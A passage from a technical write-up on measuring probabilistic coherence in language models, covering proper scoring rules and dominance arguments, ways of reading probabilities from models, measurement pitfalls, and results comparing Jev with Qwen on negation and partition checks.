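| Forecast (rise, hold, cut) | If the bank raises | If it holds | If it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
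| Subtracting 0.067: 0.433, 0.333, 0.233 | 0.487 | 0.687 | 0.887 |
| Dividing by 1.2: 0.417, 0.333, 0.250 | 0.514 | 0.681 | 0.847 |

Subtraction lowers the score by 0.0133 in every outcome, which is three times the square of 0.067. Division lowers it more if the bank holds or cuts, but increases it from 0.500 to 0.514 if the bank raises its rate. This is because division takes the most from the largest probability (0.083, against 0.05 from the smallest), which hurts the score when the most likely outcome occurs. The divided forecast is coherent, so no other forecast dominates it, but it doesn't dominate the original forecast.

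The gain can differ between outcomes when a probability reaches zero. For stated probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The Brier score falls by 0.32 if the first or second answer is true and by 1.12 if the third is true.

Dominance applies to the total penalty, not to each answer. If the bank raises its rate, lowering the probability of a rise from 0.5 to 0.433 increases that answer's squared error from 0.25 to 0.32. The total still falls because the errors on the other two answers fall by more. In that case, a user who had asked only about a rise would have been better off with the original number.

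### How the score changes the distance and the repair

The squared distance in this proof is one case of a general way to measure conflict among probabilities. A tester chooses a measure of distance between forecasts and finds the smallest distance from the stated probabilities to any coherent set. This distance is zero exactly when the stated probabilities are coherent. The sure loss is another case, in which the distance is the largest single correction.

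The method also finds conflicts that can't be found by checking answers in pairs. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to warm weather, 0.7 to rain, and 0.3 to weather that is both warm and rainy. Any two of these numbers are compatible, but all three together imply a probability of 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.2 for "warm or rainy", even if nobody asked the model about that outcome. The nearest coherent set is 0.733, 0.633 and 0.367, at a squared distance of 0.0133.

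Each strictly proper score comes with its own distance: the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for announcing p when the right probabilities are q. For the Brier score, this is the sum of the squared differences. For the logarithmic score, each event contributes

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Mathematicians call such distances Bregman divergences. Predd and colleagues prove their theorem by showing that the coherent point nearest to the stated forecast, measured by the score's divergence, scores better than that forecast in every outcome, just as it does with squared distance. The nearest point depends on the score because each score has its own divergence.

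On a partition, multiplying every answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by the same number gives the nearest coherent forecast under the logarithmic score. In the bank example that number is 0.744, and the result is about 0.427, 0.332 and 0.242. Dividing by the sum also gives the nearest coherent forecast, but under a different strictly proper score, the short logarithmic score with the sum of the probabilities added. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows that dividing by the sum minimises the distance that belongs to this score, the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence.

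| Coherent forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Short logarithmic score plus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.067 | Better by 0.013 in every outcome | Worse after a cut | Worse after a cut |
| Multiply the odds by 0.744 | Better in every outcome | Better by 0.029 in every outcome | Worse after a cut |
| Divide by 1.2 | Worse after a rise | Worse after a rise | Better by 0.018 in every outcome |

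Dividing by the sum dominates on a less familiar score but not on the two standard ones, so a tester who reports that a repair "improves accuracy whatever happens" has to name the score.

In the bank example the repairs differ by at most 0.017 on any answer, but they can differ much more. Pettigrew imagines an epidemiologist who gives 0.5 to a flu pandemic in a certain year and 0.1 to no pandemic. Adding 0.2 to each gives 0.7 and 0.3, whereas dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives 0.83 and 0.17. Division produces the more confident forecast when the stated probabilities sum to less than one, and the less confident forecast when two complementary probabilities sum to more than one.

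### A better forecast, a findable one, and a good one

People who cite the dominance theorem sometimes conflate three claims. The weakest is that a better forecast exists, which is exactly what the theorem proves for every incoherent forecast and every score it covers.

Anyone can find the better forecast without knowing the outcome. The theorem's statement doesn't imply this, but its proof does, because the nearest coherent point depends only on the stated probabilities, the score and the logical relations between the events. In the bank example, anyone can subtract 0.067 from each probability before the meeting. But the guaranteed improvement is only 0.0133 on scores between 0.5 and 0.9, and most of the penalty comes from not knowing what the bank will do.

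The theorem doesn't imply the third claim, that coherent forecasters are more accurate on average than incoherent ones, because it only compares an incoherent forecast with its own repair. Suppose that over many meetings the bank raises its rate 50% of the time, holds it 30% of the time and cuts it 20% of the time. An incoherent model that always gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has an average Brier score of 0.64. A coherent model that always gives each outcome one third scores 0.667, which is worse. Finding out whether coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate in practice requires data.

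Repair can even make a forecaster less calibrated. The calibrated model described earlier gave 0.8 or 0.2 to each of 200 statements and 0.5 to every negation. Repair replaces each pair of forecasts with the nearest coherent pair, so 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.65 and 0.35, while 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.35 and 0.65. The average squared error per probability falls from 0.205 to 0.1825, as the theorem guarantees. But claims that now get 0.65 are true 80% of the time, and claims that get 0.35 are true 20% of the time, so the model was perfectly calibrated before repair and is underconfident after it.

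The Brier score can improve while calibration gets worse because calibration is only one part of it. Joyce describes a result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who grouped claims by their stated probability and split the average Brier score into two parts. The first part measures calibration and is the squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of true claims in each group. The second is the variance of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) within each group. Both are averaged over all the claims. In this example, the first part rises from 0 to 0.0225. The second falls from 0.205 to 0.16 because the repaired probabilities separate likely negations from unlikely ones, whereas the original model gave them all 0.5.

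### Joyce's argument and Norton's objection

Joyce uses dominance to argue, without mentioning bets or money, that incoherent beliefs are irrational. A person with incoherent degrees of belief can know in advance that some other set is closer to the truth however things turn out. A coherent person is never in that position. The argument needs a measure of closeness to the truth, and the theorem covers only strictly proper measures, so Joyce has to explain why the others are unsuitable.

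The explanation has two premises. The first is that people have a reason not to rely on their beliefs if those beliefs imply that some others are probably more accurate. The second is that any coherent set of probabilities could be the right one to hold, for example for someone whose only relevant knowledge is the physical chances of a die or an urn. A measure of accuracy should therefore not give that person a reason to abandon those probabilities. Together, these premises rule out every measure that isn't strictly proper.

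Joyce also proves a dominance theorem for partitions that doesn't assume propriety. It assumes that the score is finite and continuous, that it improves whenever the probabilities move closer to the truth, and that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. Under these assumptions, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that dominates it. The finiteness condition excludes the logarithmic score.

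Aaron Bronfman objected that if several scores are reasonable and each leads to a different replacement, an incoherent person may have no replacement that is better by all of them. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.425, 0.328 and 0.247 beats the original in every outcome on all three scores, although each of the three repairs fails on at least one. A longer list of scores might still leave no common replacement, so the example doesn't answer Bronfman in general. Joyce, who discusses the objection at length, replies that it fails if one score is the correct one in a given context, and he favours the Brier score where pure accuracy is the concern. By that reasoning, the objection doesn't apply to a tester who fixes a score before the test.

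Norton's deeper objection is that such proofs are circular. Accuracy in the everyday sense only requires the penalty to fall as a probability gets closer to the truth. Countless formulas do that, and most don't favour coherence. If we replace the squares in the Brier score with cubes, a forecast of 0.414 for each of three answers gets a lower penalty than one third for each (0.343 against 0.370), whichever answer is true, even though its probabilities sum to 1.24. With fourth powers and 28 answers, the best equal forecast gives each answer 1/4, for a sum of 7. The theorem fails even with an exponent of 2.01, though for three equally likely answers the best forecast then sums to only about 1.005.

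Few of these formulas are strictly proper. Norton shows that once we choose the penalty for false claims, propriety fixes the penalty for true ones, apart from a constant. Statisticians developed strictly proper scores for forecasters whose numbers were already probabilities. Norton concludes that it is circular to use these scores to prove that beliefs must be probabilities, and that each reason Joyce gives for preferring them is circular too. If a fair measure must leave room for every coherent set of beliefs, it is unclear why it should not also leave room for incoherent ones.

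Norton also argues that the Brier score rewards lying. Someone who believes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and who weights the three outcomes by those numbers, expects the lowest penalty from announcing 0.417, 0.333 and 0.25. This result depends on giving the possibility that the bank does not raise its rate a weight of 0.7, the sum for a hold and a cut. If the chance of each outcome not happening is instead one minus its stated probability, which is 0.5 for a rise, the honest numbers have the lowest expected penalty. An incoherent forecaster has no single expected penalty, so the example is weak evidence of bias in the score.

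The best reply to the main charge is to accept that closeness to the truth isn't enough and add a fact about frequencies. Suppose a model gives the same forecast at many meetings. Its average Brier score is a constant, set by how often each outcome occurs, plus the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the actual frequencies, so the score is lowest when the forecast matches the frequencies. The cubed penalty lacks this property. If the bank raises, holds and cuts equally often, a forecast of 0.414 for each answer gets a better score than one third for each, even though one third is the actual frequency and 0.414 overstates it. This is a defect in a measure of forecasts, and recognizing it doesn't require any prior view about how people ought to form beliefs.

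This also explains why a score should allow for coherent forecasts but not incoherent ones. Any coherent set of probabilities for the bank's decision could match the frequencies over a long run of meetings. No run of meetings could have frequencies that sum to 1.24, so an incoherent forecast can never describe one correctly. The reply does assume that the frequencies of exclusive outcomes add, but this is a fact about counting.

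Norton could answer that not every degree of belief is an estimate of a frequency. In the Shafer–Dempster theory, an alternative to probability, a person who knows nothing about a question may assign zero to every answer to express ignorance rather than denial. The frequency argument doesn't show that this person is irrational, so it doesn't establish what Joyce wants to prove about belief in general. It is still enough for testing language models when they are asked for probabilities. A model that then gives zeros for a rise, a hold and a cut has made a wrong forecast, even if zeros would sensibly express ignorance in another system.

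## Ways of reading a probability from a model

A language model has no single probability for an answer. Its token probabilities describe how likely a piece of text is to come next, which can differ from how likely an event is. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone blindly drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The chance of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7% when it had to continue the story with the marble's colour. A model could state the right chance when asked for it and still write "red" almost every time.

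Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers inside and outside surgical wards. When a multiple-choice question asked how likely it was that a worker named Sam had anxiety, the model gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. In an open-ended conversation with the same figures, it picked anxiety as Sam's most likely condition, even though its calculation in the same reply put burnout at 14.6% and anxiety at 10.5%.

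A tester therefore has to choose a readout, which is a method of getting a probability from the model. Four readouts are common, and each rests on a different assumption about what its numbers mean.

### The first answer token

The tester asks "Will the bank hold its rate? Answer yes or no" and looks up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The tester then divides the probability of "yes" by the total for both words to get the model's probability that the bank will hold its rate. For a multiple-choice question, the tester gives each option a single-token label, such as A, B or C.

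This readout assumes that the first token matches the answer the model would go on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two often differ in models trained to follow instructions, which may open with a refusal or some other remark. First-token probabilities also depended more on the prompt's format than written answers did. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that the method suited older models because some could only choose among the listed options, and others followed instructions so poorly that ranking the options was the practical way to get an answer.

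Probabilities are also harder to read from models that reason before answering. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for random whole numbers and computed the probability of each reply. With default settings, the small model Qwen3-0.6B gave a probability of 0.99965 to the marker that opens its reasoning, leaving almost none for digits. Ansari switched the reasoning off, so the results describe the model without it.

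The readout also assumes that the probability of a model writing "yes" equals the probability of the event, but the marble example shows that this assumption can fail.

### A number in the reply

The tester can instead ask the model to write a probability, as Andrews and Sarkar did. This works with models whose token probabilities are not available, and the model can reason before giving its answer.

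Reading a probability from the number a model writes assumes that the number expresses a graded estimate and not just a habit of writing certain numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on only 79% of those. The habit varies widely between models. When *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked about human lifespans, round numbers made up 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities and all of GPT-4o's.

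Such coarse numbers can create incoherence or hide it. Suppose a model writes only multiples of 0.05. If it considers a rise, a hold and a cut equally likely, its estimates are consistent, but it writes 0.35 for each, for a total of 1.05. If its estimates for a statement and its negation are 0.93 and 0.04, which sum to 0.97, it writes 0.95 and 0.05, which sum to 1. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) also separates the effect of coarse values from inconsistency, in a test where models turn a number into a phrase such as "almost certain" and then back into a number. A model that only ever uses a few values can't avoid some error, and that error isn't evidence about whether its two translations agree.

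### The share of repeated samples

A third method is to randomly sample many replies to the same question and count the answers. If 60 of 100 replies predict a rise, the estimated probability is 0.6. For longer replies, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits a response into separate assertions and has a language model compare each with many other responses to the same question.

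Estimating a probability by counting sampled replies adds sampling error. For a true share of 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.016 with 1,000. Ansari avoided this error by computing the probabilities directly, and used 5,000 samples from Qwen3-0.6B as a check. Among valid replies, the most common number had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled share of 0.587.

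The larger problem is that the spread of replies may not reflect uncertainty about the event. A model that assigns a 60% chance to a rise may predict a rise every time, because that is the best single guess, and the share of replies predicting a rise would then be 1. The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the more likely answer.

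### Models that return probabilities

Some newer models return probabilities instead of text. The best known is Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes its three types of question. A yes/no question returns the probability of "yes", a choice question returns a probability for each of up to 255 options, and a score question returns a probability for each of 2 to 10 ordered levels.

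Here the tester trusts that the developer's training gave the numbers their intended meaning. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that Jev picks the most likely label but overstates its probability, and that Jev's probabilities had the largest errors of any system in the comparison. The size of the error also depends on the type of question. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev propositions whose exact probability followed from the facts supplied. The average error was 0.08 when Jev answered a yes/no question and 0.24 when it chose between "True" and "False".

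Comparing a model that gives native probabilities with an ordinary one usually also means comparing two ways of reading a probability. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) compares the native probabilities of Jev and similar models with token probabilities from general models, and warns that the reading method may influence the result. Li and colleagues checked this by reading the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in two ways, and found that its incoherence differed in both size and direction between the two.

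### Procedures that force the numbers to agree

Some procedures work well for measuring accuracy or calibration but make a coherence test worthless, because the probabilities they produce sum to one whatever the model does.

Rescaling is the simplest case. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and, when these didn't sum to one, divided each by their total. That is reasonable in a study of calibration, but it removes the discrepancy that a coherence test measures. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 1.2, while 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15 sum to 0.6, but both sets are identical after rescaling.

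A single multiple-choice question has the same effect. If the tester reads the probabilities of A, B and C from one next-token distribution, their sum cannot exceed one, and dividing each by the sum makes the total exactly one. A sum of 0.9 before the division isn't incoherent, since the remaining 0.1 is the probability of other tokens the model might have written.

Jev's choice probabilities also always sum to one, and Porcedda suspects that this hides some probability assigned to "uncertain". The results fit a pattern in which Jev divides its probability among "true", "false" and "uncertain", then drops "uncertain" and rescales the other two. With 0.400 on true, 0.233 on false and 0.367 on uncertain, the choice question would return 0.632 for "True". Porcedda inferred the uncertain share by fitting a curve, and Jev's design isn't public, so the fit doesn't establish how Jev produces its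 probabilities.

Estimating probabilities by counting sampled replies also guarantees coherence. If the tester sorts every reply to one question into "rise", "hold" or "cut", the shares sum to one even if the model answers at random.

The remedy is to ask about each event in a separate session, as Andrews and Sarkar did, and to change only the event between questions. When they put all 14 events into one query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. According to Deußer and colleagues, Jev answers questions independently even when they are sent in one request.

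A tester who asks about each outcome separately can still rescale within each question, dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". The results for "a hold" and "not a hold" can still add up to more or less than one. Dividing across the answers whose sum is under test would spoil the test, because it forces that sum to one. Multiple-choice questions can also reveal incoherence if the tester asks more than one. For example, if a model gives a rise 0.5 when the options are "rise", "hold" and "cut", but 0.4 when they are "rise" and "no rise", the two answers conflict even though each set sums to one.

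### Traps in the tokens

Token probabilities belong to exact strings, and a model can write the same answer in several ways. Suppose the next-token probabilities after "Will the bank hold its rate?" are:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 |
| "yes" with a space before it | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.35 |
| "The" | 0.20 |
| All others | 0.05 |

A tester who looks up only "Yes" and "No" gets a probability of 0.30/0.65, or 0.46, for yes. Adding the second spelling of "yes" gives 0.40/0.75, or 0.53, so omitting one spelling moves the result from above one half to below it. Lovering and colleagues therefore added up four versions of each colour, with and without a capital letter and a leading space. Ansari scored each number with and without the space, and warns that leaving one version out gives a plausible but wrong result with no sign of an error.

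Synonyms are harder to list. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, consider a question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. A model gives 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle", which leaves 0.10 for strings not on the list, such as "bathtub". Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would total only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be the top answer. This is enough for a test of accuracy, but a coherence test needs the probability itself, which for "whirlpool bath" could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65.

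Multiplying token probabilities can also mislead when one answer is the beginning of another. Suppose a model writes "1" with probability 0.9, and then either stops or adds a "7", with equal probability. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.9 for "1" and 0.45 for "17", a total of 1.35. The total exceeds one because the tester has counted every "17" as a "1" too, not because the model is incoherent. Ansari also multiplies by the probability that the model stops after the answer, which gives 0.45 for each. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the total can't exceed one when no answer begins another. They found that 24 of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, may violate that condition.

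Short codes avoid these problems but can cause confusion of their own. In an early version of their test, Deußer and colleagues numbered the options, and the code "36" turned up in a question that asked which element has atomic number 36, so they switched to letters.

The table also shows why a tester should record the total probability on the valid answers before rescaling. In the table, that total is 0.75. If it were 0.02, with 0.015 on "yes", rescaling would still give "yes" a probability of 0.75, but that figure would reflect only 2% of what the model might write. In the marble test, models without instruction training put between 0.30 and 0.54 of their probability on the two colours, while several trained models put nearly all of it there. Lovering and colleagues consider the split between the answers meaningful when the total is above roughly 0.75. In the test by Deußer and colleagues,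 the median total for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.997.

A high total shows that a model has understood the format, but its answers may still be wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues raised the total to almost 1 for all six models they tested by listing lettered options and giving one worked example, but some of the models became less accurate. The total can also depend on how the question is phrased. Li and colleagues found that it fell below 0.8 on 29.8% of the "either X or Y" questions they asked Qwen3.8-27B. A test that compares those questions with simpler ones may partly measure a difference in format.

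### Traps in the questions

A list of outcomes that omits a real possibility, such as a postponed meeting, can make a coherent model look incoherent when the tester asks about each outcome separately. In a multiple-choice question, the omission is hidden because the omitted outcome's probability goes to the listed answers. Adding a "none of these" option prevents both errors. Deußer and colleagues included this option in a task that sorts users' requests into 150 categories, and Jev chose it for 77.6% of the requests that fitted no category.

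Negated questions also need careful wording. In one dataset, Li and colleagues renamed the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" to "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking whether the label was "not no". They also wrote "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?", because English speakers can take the second form as a hint that the label is X. Two of their labels, "negative" and "contradiction", still produced double negatives, so they repeated the analysis without those labels.

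Rounding is the least harmful of these problems because its effect has a known limit. With Jev's two decimal places, rounding can change the sum for a statement and its negation by at most 0.01, and the sum for three answers by at most 0.015.

### Why a test needs repeats and rewordings

Random variation can make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose a model would give probabilities of 0.4 for a hold and 0.6 for "not a hold" without noise, but each answer has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the sum then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or 0.071. The average size of a Gaussian error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the sum differs from 1 by 0.056 on average. Reporting that average alone would wrongly suggest that the model is incoherent.

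The average signed error in this example is zero, because the sum is too high as often as it is too low. An average signed error that is clearly different from zero over many cases is therefore better evidence of incoherence than a large average absolute error. Averaging four repeats of each question also halves the typical miss, to 0.028.

Li and colleagues estimate the contribution of noise by asking everything twice. If s and s′ are the two answers about a statement, and n and n′ the two about its negation, they average

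|(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2

over all pairs. Any fixed incoherence cancels in the subtractions, so only noise remains. In the example above, the quantity inside the bars has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average size of 0.080, and dividing by √2 gives back 0.056. The tester then compares the observed violation with this noise floor. The formula is exact for Gaussian noise and approximate for other kinds.

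Noise near zero causes a bias that repeated readings can't remove, because a probability cannot go below zero. If one of ten answers is certain and the other nine are impossible, the same noise, cut off at 0 and 1, adds 0.02 on average to each impossible answer and subtracts 0.02 from the certain one. The ten probabilities then sum to about 1.16 on average. A test with many unlikely labels can therefore show a sum consistently above 1 because of noise.

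Probabilities can also vary for reasons other than sampling. Identical requests to Jev return slightly different probabilities, so Porcedda asked each question ten times and averaged the results. Ansari computed token probabilities for the same models on two machines with different number formats. Making the two results match would typically have required moving about 1.7% of the probability, and the most likely number differed in 3.8% of cases.

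Repeating a question doesn't show how much the answer depends on its wording. A model may give the same answer every time to one phrasing but a different answer when the phrasing changes slightly. Li and colleagues asked about the same event as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", and Jev's two probabilities differed by 0.060 on average. That was nearly as large as the average gap between one and the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation. They used only one phrasing of each form, so part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording. Porcedda's dataset varies the wording by presenting 92 problems in 365 versions, as prose, tables, counts or ratios. A tester can average over such versions to separate the effect of wording from incoherence that persists across them.

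### A checklist for a test on a partition

1. State in every question that exactly one of the answers is true, and add "none of these" unless the facts rule it out.
2. Ask about each answer, its negation and some combinations in separate sessions, changing only the event.
3. Keep the model version, temperature, reasoning setting and hardware the same throughout.
4. Compare models with the same readout, and check whether a second readout gives the same ranking.
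5. With token probabilities, add up the spellings, make sure no answer begins another, and record the total on valid answers.
6. Save the original numbers, and never rescale across the answers under test.
7. Ask every question at least twice and in several wordings, then report the signed and absolute errors beside the noise floor.
8. Repeat the analysis without double negatives.

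## Tests on one set of exclusive labels

The smallest partition is a statement and its negation. Freedman and Toni tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on such pairs. They had GPT-4o write uncertain claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and then a negation of each. They removed near-duplicates and unusable claims, which left 517, and checked the negations by hand. Six models rated 400 claims and their negations, and GPT-4o rated 100. Each model gave its confidence in each statement five times, and Freedman and Toni used the average as the model's probability for that statement.

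Across the seven models, the two probabilities missed a sum of one by more than 0.15 on an average of 64% of pairs. The share was 46% for GPT-4o and 90.5% for the small model Llama 3. GPT-4o missed by more than 0.10 on 59% of its pairs. When the models were told to think step by step, the average share above 0.15 was 65%. In a more elaborate method, the models wrote arguments for and against each claim, rated them and combined the ratings. This cut Llama 3's share to 61.5% but raised the share for Google's Gemma from 50% to 75%.

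Random sampling doesn't explain these misses. Freedman and Toni also averaged the numbers GPT-4o might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, which removes most of the sampling variation. The share above 0.15 was then 52%. They ran the open models in a compressed form that may have made them worse, but this doesn't apply to GPT-4o.

A count of large misses doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong. Finding out takes more questions about the same case.

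### Ten questions about each case

In September 2026, Li and colleagues asked ten linked questions about each of 160 cases. A hundred cases came from ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The label is "entailment" if the second sentence is definitely true given the first, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. In one pair, the first sentence is about what routine screening for substance abuse would require of emergency clinicians, and the second is a claim that screening has no effect on prevention. Of 100 people who labelled this pair, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. The other 60 cases came from PubMedQA, where the labels describe whether passages from a medical paper support answering a research question "yes" or "no", or leave the answer uncertain.

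Call the three labels X, Y and Z. For each label the researchers asked three yes/no questions, which makes nine, and the tenth asked the model to choose a label:

- s(X) is the probability of "yes" to "Is it true that the label is X?"
- n(X) is the probability of "yes" to "Is it true that the label is not X?"
- d(X) is the probability of "yes" to "Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?"
- c(X) is the probability of X in the choice question.

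The questions behind n(X) and d(X) describe the same event in different words. The researchers put all ten questions to Jev, which returns probabilities directly, and to Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off. For Qwen, they read the probability of its first answer token. They also had Qwen write its probabilities as numbers, but only for s and n. The table gives the average size of the miss on each check.

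| Check | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|
| s(X) + n(X) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| s(X) + d(X) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| s(X) + s(Y) + s(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| d(X) = s(Y) + s(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| d(X) = n(X) | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| s(X) = c(X) | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| s(Y) is at most n(X) and d(X) | 0.013 | 0.033 |

Neither system is coherent, because both have complementarity errors well above their noise floors. Jev's noise floor, which the researchers estimated by asking it every question twice, is 0.013, about a fifth of its error. Qwen's first-token readout has a noise floor of 0.006 and an error of 0.293.

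Complementarity is the one check that the researchers ran on all three readouts, using 480 pairs of a statement and its negation:

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

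A program that treats a statement as true only when its probability is above one half would treat both the statement and its negation as false in 196 of the 480 pairs if it used Qwen's first-token readout. If it used Qwen's written probabilities, it would more often make the opposite error and treat both as true.

Qwen's pairs of written probabilities are less likely than Jev's to have a sum more than 0.1 away from one, but their average error is almost twice as large. This is probably because Qwen wrote only eight different values in 960 answers, and 70% of the answers were 0.95 or 0.05. A pair of 0.95 and 0.05 sums to exactly one, but a pair with 0.95 twice is off by 0.9.

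### Whether the comparison is fair

If a model gives one answer a probability near 0 and the other a probability near 1, the two will sum to nearly 1. Greater confidence could therefore make a model look more coherent. Li and colleagues checked this on the 253 pairs for which Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave the statement similar probabilities. Jev's sums missed 1 by 0.028 and Qwen's by 0.257, a gap as large as before.

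Confidence affects the two systems differently. Jev's average miss is 0.142 when its answer about the label is within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when that answer is within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Qwen's first-token miss falls only from 0.296 to 0.272. Qwen often gives a label a low probability without giving its negation a high one. For the label "entailment", it gives the statement an average probability of 0.11 and its negation only 0.42.

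Double negatives such as "not contradiction" don't explain the gap either. Without the labels "contradiction" and "negative", Jev's miss falls to 0.057 but Qwen's rises to 0.385, because Qwen was most coherent on those two labels.

The study has no paraphrase control, so some of the measured incoherence could come from sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues cite an earlier audit of Jev on topic classification that found an average complementarity error of 0.016, no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

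Jev's three single-label probabilities sum to more than one in 159 of 160 cases. If the wording only added random error to the answers, the sums would fall below one about as often as above it, so random error can't be the main cause. A consistent effect of the phrase "Is it true that the label is" could be, and only rewording the questions would show whether it is.

Other audits support the ranking of the two kinds of system, though not the exact numbers. Jevify, a code repository that tests 4,749 families of related questions, reports a sure loss of 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models not tuned for the task.

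Asking the questions together made GPT-OSS-120B almost coherent but didn't help Jev. When Li and colleagues sent all ten questions in one request, Jev's complementarity miss was still 0.064.

### One bias, counted once or three times

Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for the single labels and 2/3 for their complements, whichever label is right. Comparing the model's averages with these targets shows which form of question produces the incoherence.

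| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | (not asked) |

Jev gives each single label 0.047 too much probability, while its negations are only 0.007 too high on average. A negation pair contains one single-label question, so its sum is too high by 0.047 + 0.007 = 0.054. A partition contains three, so its sum is too high by 3 × 0.047 = 0.141. The same single-label bias accounts for most of the excess in both checks, even though the partition check looks much worse than the complementarity check.

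The sure loss corrects for part of this difference because it divides by the number of bets. For Jev's average answers, it is 0.054/2 = 0.027 on the pair and 0.141/3 = 0.047 on the partition. The partition is still the more sensitive test because the bias affects every question in it.

Biases can also cancel. Jev's probability for "Y or Z" is 0.043 too low, which almost exactly offsets the excess on X, so s(X) + d(X) averages 1.004. The sum still typically differs from 1 by 0.054, so the average alone makes Jev look more coherent than it is. Qwen's first-token readout seems to do well on additivity for a similar reason. Its probability for "Y or Z" is only 0.041 below the sum of its separate probabilities for Y and Z, because all three are too low.

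The table also shows that most of Qwen's first-token errors don't come from the word "not". The model gives too little probability to the complement of a label even when the question lists the other two labels instead of using a negation. When Qwen writes its probabilities, its average for single labels is almost right and its probabilities for negations are slightly too high. Its pairs therefore sum to more than one by the same amount as Jev's, but for a different reason.

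Each label applies to one case in three on average, so Jev's 0.380 is a calibration error as well as an incoherence. A calibration study using Jev's choice questions would not detect it, because those probabilities always sum to one.

### What support theory predicts

People show a similar contrast between pairs and larger partitions. In one experiment, participants estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

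The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

support(A) / (support(A) + support(B)).

The theory makes three predictions:

1. The probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, because swapping A and B leaves the denominator unchanged.
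2. The probabilities of three or more exclusive answers sum to more than one, because "not X" brings less evidence to mind than Y and Z do separately.
3. Replacing "not X" with "Y or Z" raises its probability, because naming the alternatives brings more evidence to mind.

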